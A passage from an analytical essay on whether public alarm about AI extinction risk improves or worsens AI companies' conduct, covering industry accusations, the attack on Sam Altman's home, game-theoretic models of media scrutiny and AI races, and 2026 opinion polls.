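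Huang has accused the cybersecurity industry of creating a problem to sell the solution, and he told Axios in July that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". In September he went further, telling CBS News that the labs were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". At least one piece of evidence supports him. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm caused by its models, as long as it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports.

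Altman has made a similar accusation, though he runs one of the companies that critics suspect. In an interview at the G20 meeting in September 2026, he said that doomerism "for the sake of trying to have more power, control or enforce a worldview" was really bad, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. He criticized blind optimism just as strongly and named nobody. But in August he had said he worried that people frightened by AI might want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a reference to Amodei in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). An OpenAI executive had also told staff in April that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", according to Platformer. Less than two weeks after the G20 interview, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down.

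The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei's call for a slowdown was really an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026).

Most heads of the largest technology companies spent years playing down talk of extinction, which suggests that such talk is not especially good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Their positions have since diverged. In September 2026 Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown, while Nadella welcomed "deliberate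 pacing" but didn't want a handful of labs to control it, according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

This record is strong evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole invented the fear of extinction. It is weaker evidence in defence of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose interests differ from Meta's or Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware observed that developers of the leading Western models favoured a slowdown, while companies that back "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify, were far less keen. Each camp roughly favours what suits its business model. Huang's optimism and Amodei's pessimism both fit this pattern, so their motives can't show which of them is right.

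Some of the alarm is also hard to explain as advertising. Jacob Coxon, who insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", accused his own employer of acting irresponsibly. Alexander pointed out that the lab leaders' warnings are older than their companies.

A self-interested warning can still improve a company's conduct. Amodei not only called for a slowdown but also proposed giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside the leading labs, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Even if Amodei's real aim were to burden his rivals, the evaluators could find faults in Anthropic's models. The self-interest complaint is much more serious when the proposed rule exempts its sponsor or, like the Illinois bill, protects it.

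### Feeding the race

In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By the end of the year he had co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others. Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and he and Altman feared that other people would build it badly. In 2021 several OpenAI employees, including Amodei, left to found Anthropic because they thought they could be more careful. Musk supported a call for a six-month halt to AI development in March 2023, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

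People have a strong reason to build AI first if they believe that it could be catastrophic, that somebody will build it anyway, and that most others would build it carelessly. Each founder who acts on this reasoning adds a competitor, which may push all of the companies to hurry. Even founders who are more careful than their rivals could therefore increase the danger.

Perhaps the best support for this argument comes from Altman. He wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of artificial general intelligence, had done more than anyone else to speed it up, partly because his warnings had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

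Alarm could have a similar effect on governments, because rival countries that hear a model is dangerous also learn that it is powerful. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to TimesLIVE. He called for stronger AI security, but a government in that position might also decide that it needs a similar model of its own.

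Fear of AI is not the only thing driving the race, though. Google bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed. Zuckerberg and Huang do not fear extinction and still want to move quickly. President Trump, who called the danger "a HOAX", also wrote that "Whoever wins AI, WINS". If Altman and Amodei had never worried about AI, other companies would probably have built large models anyway, though perhaps a year or two later.

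Alarm can also produce calls to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman, Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis all backed some form of slower, coordinated development. But a lab leader who wants everyone to slow down needs rivals to agree, whereas fear can lead a founder to start a new lab without anyone's permission. Alarm can therefore speed up the race much more easily than it can stop it, unless it also makes agreement more likely.

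### Violence

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. The authorities said the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later. No one was hurt. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reported that police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas whose writings warned of "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

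Altman responded that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Semafor, *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said more bluntly that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, 2026).

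The mechanism Lehane had in mind is plausible. Somebody who sincerely believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified. If a message reaches 100 million people, it would produce two attackers even if it pushed only one in 50 million towards violence.

But the San Francisco case is weak evidence that alarm has this effect. The suspect pleaded not guilty in May, and his lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, where prosecutors present some of their evidence, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Illness and rhetoric could both have played a part, since an ill person may act on an idea from public debate.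 The campaign group PauseAI said the suspect had posted about 34 messages on its online forum over two years. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. The Indianapolis note didn't mention extinction.

Platformer replied sharply to Altman's appeal for calm. Its author, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that Altman and other AI executives had spent a decade describing AI as a threat to humanity. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer also argued that people are less likely to turn to violence if they think they can control AI companies through votes and laws, and that OpenAI had repeatedly fought such laws. Altman may still be right that inflammatory language is dangerous, but his own warnings make it hard for him to blame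 outsiders.

The appeal for calm also blurs the difference between alarm and scrutiny. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that Altman wrote that "words have power too" and said someone had told him an "incendiary" article about him made things more dangerous. The article was a *New Yorker* investigation of his record as chief executive. If people treated such investigations as incitement, a company could use an attack to escape scrutiny that might make it more careful, which would add to the harm of the violence itself. Campaigners seem aware of this. The Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about AI, condemned the attack, and Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, told readers who share his fears that "nothing hurts your cause more".

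### How to test the complaints

Huang's claim about investment would gain support if labs cut their safety teams and budgets after a surge of alarm, and labs that lost more funding made deeper cuts. It would look wrong if safety spending held steady or rose while total spending fell. Total AI investment is the easiest figure to find, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

Whether alarm produces bad rules depends on what lawmakers respond to. Kuran and Sunstein's theory fits if lawmakers pass strict rules after vivid stories, ignore less vivid risks that experts rate as equally serious, and keep the rules after the evidence is discredited. If the rules mostly match what specialists had recommended before the story broke, alarm has only sped up sensible legislation. Love Canal is a mixed case, because federal officials were drafting a law on abandoned waste before the panic began.

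If companies warn about AI out of self-interest, they should stop when the warnings start to hurt them, and they should lobby for rules that spare them or hurt smaller rivals. Internal documents would be the best evidence of their motives. It would be strong evidence against the self-interest complaint if a company kept warning when doing so significantly hurt its own interests, or if it supported strict rules for the largest developers and exemptions for small ones.

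Showing that alarm speeds up the AI race would require evidence that fear led people to found or fund labs that would not otherwise have existed, and that established labs then sped up in response. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic supports the first claim. The best evidence against the argument would be a verified slowdown that resulted from the alarm of September 2026.

The claim that alarm leads to violence is the hardest to test because attacks are so rare. Researchers could check whether attacks on AI companies become more common in the months after a surge of alarm, and whether the attackers believed the warnings or had other grievances, such as a nearby data centre. If attacks were no more common after Coxon's post than before it, the link between alarm and violence would look much weaker.

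## What formal models predict

Researchers can use a formal model to compare the same company with and without public pressure, which they cannot do with a real lab. Most models that give the public a role come from evolutionary game theory. In these models, each player in a large population follows a simple strategy and earns a payoff that depends on what the others do. Players copy those who are doing better, so strategies that earn more than average become more common.

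### A market with good and bad media

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* to ask whether press coverage could make AI products safer without government regulation. They had in mind cases such as Google improving its AI search answers after one of them recommended putting glue on pizza.

In one model, creators make AI products and users decide whether to adopt them. A creator can make its product safe at an extra cost *c*, or leave it unsafe. It gains *b* whenever a user adopts its product, safe or not. The user gains *g* from a safe product and loses a larger amount, *h*, from an unsafe one.

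Users can't see for themselves which products are safe. Some adopt everything and some adopt nothing. Others follow bad media, which don't investigate and are no more reliable than a coin flip. The rest pay *m* to follow good media, which investigate creators and are right with probability *q*. The average payoffs are:

| User's strategy | Creator, if safe | Creator, if unsafe | User, if safe | User, if unsafe |
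|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | *b* − *c* | *b* | *g* | −*h* |
| Never adopt | −*c* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow bad media | 0.5*b* − *c* | 0.5*b* | 0.5*g* | −0.5*h* |
| Follow good media | *qb* − *c* | (1 − *q*)*b* | *qg* − *m* | −(1 − *q*)*h* − *m* |

The two creator columns show when safety pays. In each of the first three rows, a safe creator earns exactly *c* less than an unsafe one. Those users treat safe and unsafe products alike, so the creator pays for safety and gets nothing back. Only followers of good media reward it. They adopt a safe product with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*, so safety brings the creator an extra (2*q* − 1)*b* from each of them. If a share *s* of users follow good media, safety pays when

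*s*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*.

With the paper's values of *q* = 0.9, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.1, the left side is 0.32*s*, so safe creators do better than unsafe ones once more than about 31% of users follow good media, even if the rest ignore the subject. If good media were right only 70% of the time, the share would have to be above 62.5%. At 60% accuracy, safe creators would do worse even if every user followed good media.

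The condition also implies that a small campaign can do little through customers alone. If 0.3% of users followed good media (more than the share of ChatGPT's users that QuitGPT claims) and the rest ignored the media, the creator would profit from safety only if it cost less than 0.24% of what the creator gained from adoption. Some precautions cost that little, but delaying a model for months costs more.

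### Why fear has to discriminate

A small extension of the condition gives a precise meaning to discriminating scrutiny. (The extension is this text's own and does not appear in the paper.) Let *t* be the chance that an attentive user adopts a safe product, and *f* the chance that the same user adopts an unsafe one. Safety then pays when

*s*(*t* − *f*)*b* > *c*.

The paper's version is the special case in which *t* = *q* and *f* = 1 − *q*. If attentive users are so alarmed that they refuse every product, *t* and *f* are both 0, and if they trust every product enough to adopt it, both are 1. In either case the difference between *t* and *f* is zero, so a creator that cares only about its earnings has no reason to pay for safety.

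Public worry can therefore encourage safety by leading more users to follow good media, and discourage it by making those users adopt fewer products. Suppose that 25% of users follow good media, with the other numbers as before. The left side of the condition is 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 cost of safety, so creators make unsafe products. An alarming news story then raises the share of users who follow good media to 40%. The left side rises to 0.128, so creators make safe products. But suppose the story also makes those users so nervous that they adopt only half of the products they would otherwise have chosen. Now *t* is 0.45 and *f* is 0.05, and the left side drops to 0.064, which is lower than the 0.08 before the story.

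Symbolic compliance raises *f*, the share of unsafe companies' products that attentive users adopt. If unsafe companies learn to publish the right policies and *f* rises from 10% to 60%, the share of users who must be attentive for safety to be profitable rises from 31% to 83%.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar problem in words. Customers often know an industry's reputation better than the quality of a particular product, so a careless firm can benefit from its competitors' higher standards, and firms may take less care than they should. The paper describes everyday faults in AI products as fairly visible, because reviewers and benchmarks document them. It has no evidence about rare and severe accidents, because none had happened yet. People who fear frontier AI worry most about such accidents, which are also the most likely to make the public judge the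 industry as a whole.

The same calculation applies to hiring if *b* is the value of a good engineer, *t* is the chance that the engineer will join a careful lab, and *f* is the chance that the engineer will join a careless one. A campaign that persuades engineers to avoid every lab equally gives no lab a reason to improve.

### How trust breeds carelessness

The condition describes what creators will do for a given audience, but the audience also changes. Users benefit from paying for good media only when the market has a real mixture of safe and unsafe products. In one of the paper's settings (*g* = 0.4, *h* = 0.8, *m* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.9), the payoffs in the table imply that a user does better to adopt everything once more than about 88% of creators are safe, because checking then loses the user more than it saves. When fewer than about 30% are safe, the user does better to adopt nothing.

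This produces a cycle, which Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found in their simulations:

1. Users turn to good media, and safe creators prosper.
2. When nearly all products are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything.
3. Unsafe creators exploit the trusting users and multiply.
4. Users get hurt and return to good media, which brings the safe creators back.

Safety is never permanent in the model. If every creator is safe and every user is trusting, that state is unstable whenever safety costs anything. The state where every creator is unsafe and no user adopts anything is stable.

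Small differences in the starting population can change the outcome. When being safe reduced a creator's payoff by 0.2, the cycles continued indefinitely if half the creators began as safe, but the market collapsed if only 45% did. With that reduction, being safe gives creators a higher payoff only when more than 62.5% of users follow good media. The number of safe creators therefore falls at first, and good media must gain enough followers before the safe creators disappear.

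Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then ran the model from 1,172,286 starting states, using the lower safety cost of 0.1. Of these, 38.6% ended in unsafe development that nobody adopted. The average cooperation rate across all starting states was 0.54. That figure averages how often creators make safe products and how often users adopt, so it doesn't mean that 54% of products were safe. The 38.6% isn't a forecast, because the researchers spaced their starting states evenly and nobody knows where in that range the real AI industry began.

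With the other values fixed, cooperation also broke down once safety cost creators more than about 0.25, or good media cost users more than about 0.35. Since a creator gains 0.4 from each adoption, the first limit means that media pressure can support safety measures costing up to roughly 60% of that gain. This result assumes that good media are right 90% of the time, and higher costs require more accurate media.

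A second version of the model produces more hopeful results. It simulates 100 individual users and 50 individual creators, each of whom occasionally tries a new strategy at random. Even when every creator started out unsafe and every user refused to adopt, these populations regularly reached high levels of cooperation. A few creators tried safety, a few users tried good media, and both groups benefited from each other. Such experiments would be much rarer with only a handful of frontier labs, although a lab that succeeded with a safer product would also make up a larger share of the market than one creator does in the model.

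*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a model where users deal with a developer repeatedly and "trust" means checking its work less often. The populations settle into one of three states: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that almost everybody adopts, or safe AI that almost everybody adopts. The safe state arises when the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of developing safely and the burden of checking is low enough that users can still do it occasionally.

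In one set of simulations, developers worked safely when users could check on them cheaply, even though the penalty for unsafe work was only a fifth of the cost of safety. When a check cost an eighth of the benefit of a safe product, developers swung between safe and unsafe work. When it cost a quarter, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and users eventually abandoned AI. Making companies easier to inspect may therefore do more good than making people more afraid of them, because cheap inspection doesn't depend on fear, which tends to fade in quiet periods.

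### Who will pay for accurate reporting

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that the good media are reliable. It models developers, users, regulators and commentators. Commentators can pay to investigate, or save the money and guess. They gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. Regulators can pay to enforce the rules or do nothing, and they benefit when users adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales.

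A commentator who investigates always gets the answer right, while one who guesses is wrong with probability *p*. Investigating therefore pays when

*y* × *p* × (*r* + *w*) > *k*,

where *y* is the share of users who follow commentators, *r* is the reputation gained by being right, *w* is the reputation lost by being wrong and *k* is the cost of investigating. If a guess is wrong half the time, *r* and *w* are both 1 and *k* is 0.5, at least half of users must be listening before it is worth investigating. If an investigation costs 5, then *r* and *w* must add up to more than 10 even when everyone is listening.

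In the simulations, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators gained little by being right (*r*) and lost little by being wrong (*w*). This is a problem for anyone relying on alarm to improve companies' conduct. If a frightening false story attracts as many readers as a careful true one, *r* and *w* are close to zero, and commentators seeking an audience have little reason to check their facts.

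When commentators reported accurately on developers, developers behaved safely without enforcement, and regulators stopped enforcing the rules. When commentators reported on regulators instead, users adopted AI only if the regulator was doing its job, so effective regulation became more important. Full cooperation was then stable over a wide range of conditions, but not when regulation was very expensive and users got a small benefit even from unsafe AI.

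I think the first of these results is less reassuring than it looks. If regulators stop working because journalists do their job, users have no protection when the journalism gets worse. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the four-party model, say that ensuring safety in all circumstances requires enforcement, mainly by governments.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four parts. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and developers mostly behaved safely when commentators investigated them. These results agree with the mathematics but are weak support for it. The prompts listed every payoff, so the test mainly showed how the language models respond to a table of numbers.

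### Harm to people who never chose the product

In the media model, an unsafe product harms only the user who adopts it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give the example of a health app that misinforms a patient, and they acknowledge that representing wider harms to society would require a substantially different model.

The omission matters a great deal for frontier AI. Suppose an unsafe product is as useful to its buyer as a safe one and harms only strangers, as when criminals use a chatbot to attack a hospital. A selfish user then has no reason to pay for good media, because the information would never change what they do. The share of attentive users falls to zero, and the creator's incentive to be safe disappears. Some real users, such as QuitGPT's supporters, care about harm to others, but it would take a great many of them to restore that incentive.

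The model's media are also simplified: each user follows only one source, and sources can be inaccurate but not biased. A newspaper that always exaggerates danger would lower both *t* and *f*, and one that always praises new products would raise both.

The harms from frontier AI that alarm most people would fall on everyone, including the companies and their rivals. Models of AI races cover such harms, and most of these models leave out customers.

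### What changes when companies race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

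Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same safety level *x*. One team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning is worth *xe* more than losing, so it gains *dxe*/μ. But it wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and would now be a little more likely to cause a disaster when it did, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *x* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is

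1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*. With μ = 1 and the greatest enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

In this model, a cautious team can lose the whole prize to a reckless one, a risk the media model left out. Customers don't reward a team for being careful, and a disaster hurts the team just as much if a rival causes it.

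The paper doesn't discuss public alarm, but its definition of enmity implies that fear of the technology makes the race safer, while fear of competitors makes it more dangerous. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0, so that *e* is 0.5. If it comes to value a disaster at −100, a rival's success is three-quarters of the way up the scale from disaster to victory, so *e* falls to 0.25. If there are five teams and they all change their minds in this way, the risk drops from 60% to 20%. If they instead decide that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, *e* rises to 1 and the risk rises to 80%.

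### Does fear of a shared disaster slow anyone down?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. In this model, two players decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI first. Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

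- for the player who deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other player, −(1 − π)*D*

The advantage of going first over waiting is π*V* − *I*. The harm from the disaster cancels out because a player who waits suffers just as much if the rival's AI goes wrong, so making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change the decision. Tan concludes that even "warning shots", meaning smaller disasters along the way, would not stop the race.

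The result gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If a player puts its own chance of building a safe AI at 70% and its rival's at 60%, going first has an extra benefit of 0.1*D*, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium, and so the incentive to hurry, grows with the severity of the disaster. This is a formal version of the argument that fear led people to found OpenAI and Anthropic.

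Tan proposes making the company that deploys an unsafe AI liable for the damage, or sharing the prize with the loser. Liability works because only the company that deploys bears it, so it doesn't cancel out. Public blame would also count against deploying if it fell mainly on the company responsible, but if people blamed the whole industry, the blame would cancel out along with *D*.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that a rival will deploy an equally risky system if the first player holds back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If one firm slows down and the other follows, the danger falls.

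Fear of a shared disaster can then restrain the firms. Both race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At levels in between, the firms may race or hold each other to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The boundaries depend on three rates. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate of 1 as its rival's capability increases, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Only racing is stable when the effective danger is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint is possible, and above 1, racing forever is impossible. If safety research speeds up to three-quarters of the firms' top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so restraint becomes easier to sustain.

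Even indiscriminate blame could do some good here. If an accident at any lab would lead an angry public to shut down the whole industry, both firms would lose their profits, as they would in a disaster. Each would have a reason to slow down as long as it expected the other to do the same. Anthropic's warning to investors about such a backlash suggests that companies consider this possibility. But the firms would have to believe in advance that an accident would lead to a shutdown, and each would have to be able to see whether the other was slowing down.

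### Would more openness help?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced models. The longer a firm can race before its rival notices, the more it gains by cheating. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can break down if detection takes longer than a certain time. This is a reason to scrutinize the models labs have built internally as well as those they have released.

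Armstrong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a comfortable advantage can be careful, but one with a rival close behind takes risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise found that when states learn their rivals' capabilities, they compete less if one is far ahead, but a close race can become more dangerous.

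The models' predictions differ partly because the competitors use information for different purposes. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team makes one decision, so it can use information only to judge how much risk it needs to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep reacting to each other, so they can also use information to detect cheating. Their model is closer to a slowdown agreement among labs. Without any agreement, publishing a ranking of the labs' capabilities might just show the second-placed lab how near it is to the front. Publishing information about a lab's precautions carries less of this danger.

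### Pressure on one lab or on all of them

Even well-aimed pressure may reach only one company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe if they race, and 69 months with a 4.1% risk if they follow a common rule that serves their joint interests. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison shows how much coordination could matter if they hold, not how dangerous AI is.

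When one lab slowed to the coordinated pace on its own, its rivals slowed only part of the way, and risk fell much less than under a common rule. This is still a better outcome than in the earlier worked example, where the rival didn't slow down at all and pressure on a careful lab raised the overall risk. Gan notes that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided and won't always reinforce restraint.

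The model's results also suggest that the public should pay attention to both how fast labs are going and how much safety work they do. In the model, forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety reduced the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much by hurrying.

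All of these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly, but people under pressure may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They had far less to lose than a company does, and they had no colleagues to object. But if labs behave at all similarly, campaigners who slow down one lab should also watch what it does when it tries to catch up.

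## Surveys and experiments on worry and warnings

A modeler can choose any level of public worry, but pollsters have to measure it, and experimenters can try to change it. Surveys and experiments both cover the first step from public worry to company conduct, before any customer, employee or legislator has acted.

### How worried people are

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In 2021, 37% were more concerned.

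Almost all of that rise happened between December 2022, when the figure was 38%, and August 2023, when it was 52%. The figure has hardly moved since. A change of wording can't explain the jump, because only the 2021 question described AI in different words (Pew Research Center, 2026). OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 might explain it, as might the statement on extinction that the heads of the leading labs signed the following spring. Pew's figures don't show whether people were reacting to the technology or to the warnings about it.

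The overall share of adults who were more concerned has stayed flat since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Other pollsters found different trends, so whether worry appears to be growing depends on the poll. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University, in a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, found that the share was 55% in March 2026, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, 2026).

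The gap between Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% probably comes from the answers each poll offered. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% of them did. Quinnipiac also asks about people's day-to-day lives, while Gallup asks about society. Gallup's lower figure doesn't show that the public was calmer, because only 9% of its respondents thought AI does more good than harm, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's next poll, in September. Pessimists and optimists alike seem to choose the middle answer.

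Wording matters even more when the subject is extinction. Three American polls asked about it within about a month in the autumn of 2026. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Politico gave 2,064 adults a scale of risk running up to near-certainty, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 adults how high they thought the risk was, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

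| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

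Nearly three-quarters of Americans worry about extinction, but two-thirds don't think the risk is high. These answers are consistent, since someone who puts the risk at 5% might well be "somewhat concerned" and still not call it high. A campaigner and a sceptic could therefore each choose a true figure to support very different headlines.

Jacob Coxon's resignation and the lab leaders' calls for a slowdown all came in September 2026, so the polls also give a rough idea of how a burst of alarm affects opinion. Everyday attitudes barely changed. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who saw more harm than good from AI went from 55% in March to 53% after the warnings. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September 64% told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that it was developing too quickly, as Labow reported in *Most adults think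 AI is developing too fast* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents in September, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

None of these questions was about extinction, so the answers might not show a rise in that fear. But 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news about the slowdown, so most people had heard at least part of the argument. The warnings may have done more to put AI on the political agenda than to change what people thought of it.

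### What people want from companies and governments

Large majorities of Americans say they want outsiders to check on AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Mentioning slower development makes the result more informative, because almost everyone supports safety when it requires no tradeoff. But the question didn't mention any downside for respondents themselves, such as a higher subscription price or a less capable chatbot.

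In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The same share, 73%, worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Opinion abroad seems similar. In a Politico poll of six countries, the share who preferred pausing AI development to continuing it ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, as Digi24 reported in *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

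How much people want to slow AI development also depends on the options a poll offers. In a Politico poll in the United States, 48% backed a pause when the alternative was to carry on. Quinnipiac offered more options. In its poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Some of the support for a pause probably comes from people who would choose a slowdown if the pollster offered one.

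It is less clear whom people would trust to do the checking. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it well. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. People who distrust both the companies and the government may accept only independent experts, and majorities favoured independent expert testing in a 2025 Gallup survey.

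The overall share of people who lack confidence in the companies was also 59% in 2024, but the gap between the parties has grown since then. The share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. If that continues, a lab might find that pleasing one party's supporters annoys the other's, and could decide to please whichever party is in power.

People can also worry about AI without rejecting it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 19% expected one on the economy. People therefore distinguish between uses of AI. In the models of media and markets, it mattered whether they also distinguish between careful and careless companies. Polls that ask about "AI companies" as a group can't show whether they do.

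### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics think that warnings about extinction and other AI catastrophes draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis.

Warnings about extinction could plausibly distract people from AI's present harms. People have limited attention, so someone who spends the morning reading about the end of the world has less left for a program that unfairly rejects job applicants. The prospect of extinction also makes other harms seem smaller and less urgent. And a company may prefer to talk about extinction, because a hypothetical catastrophe rarely leads to a lawsuit this year, while a biased product might.

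The argument is even stronger for institutions, because their time and money are limited in a way that people's feelings aren't. Suppose a legislative committee has time for four hearings on AI, and a charitable foundation has $10 million to give to AI research. If three of the hearings and $8 million of the grants go to catastrophic risks, less time and money remain for work on present harms. This can happen even if every legislator and grant officer cares about discrimination as much as before.

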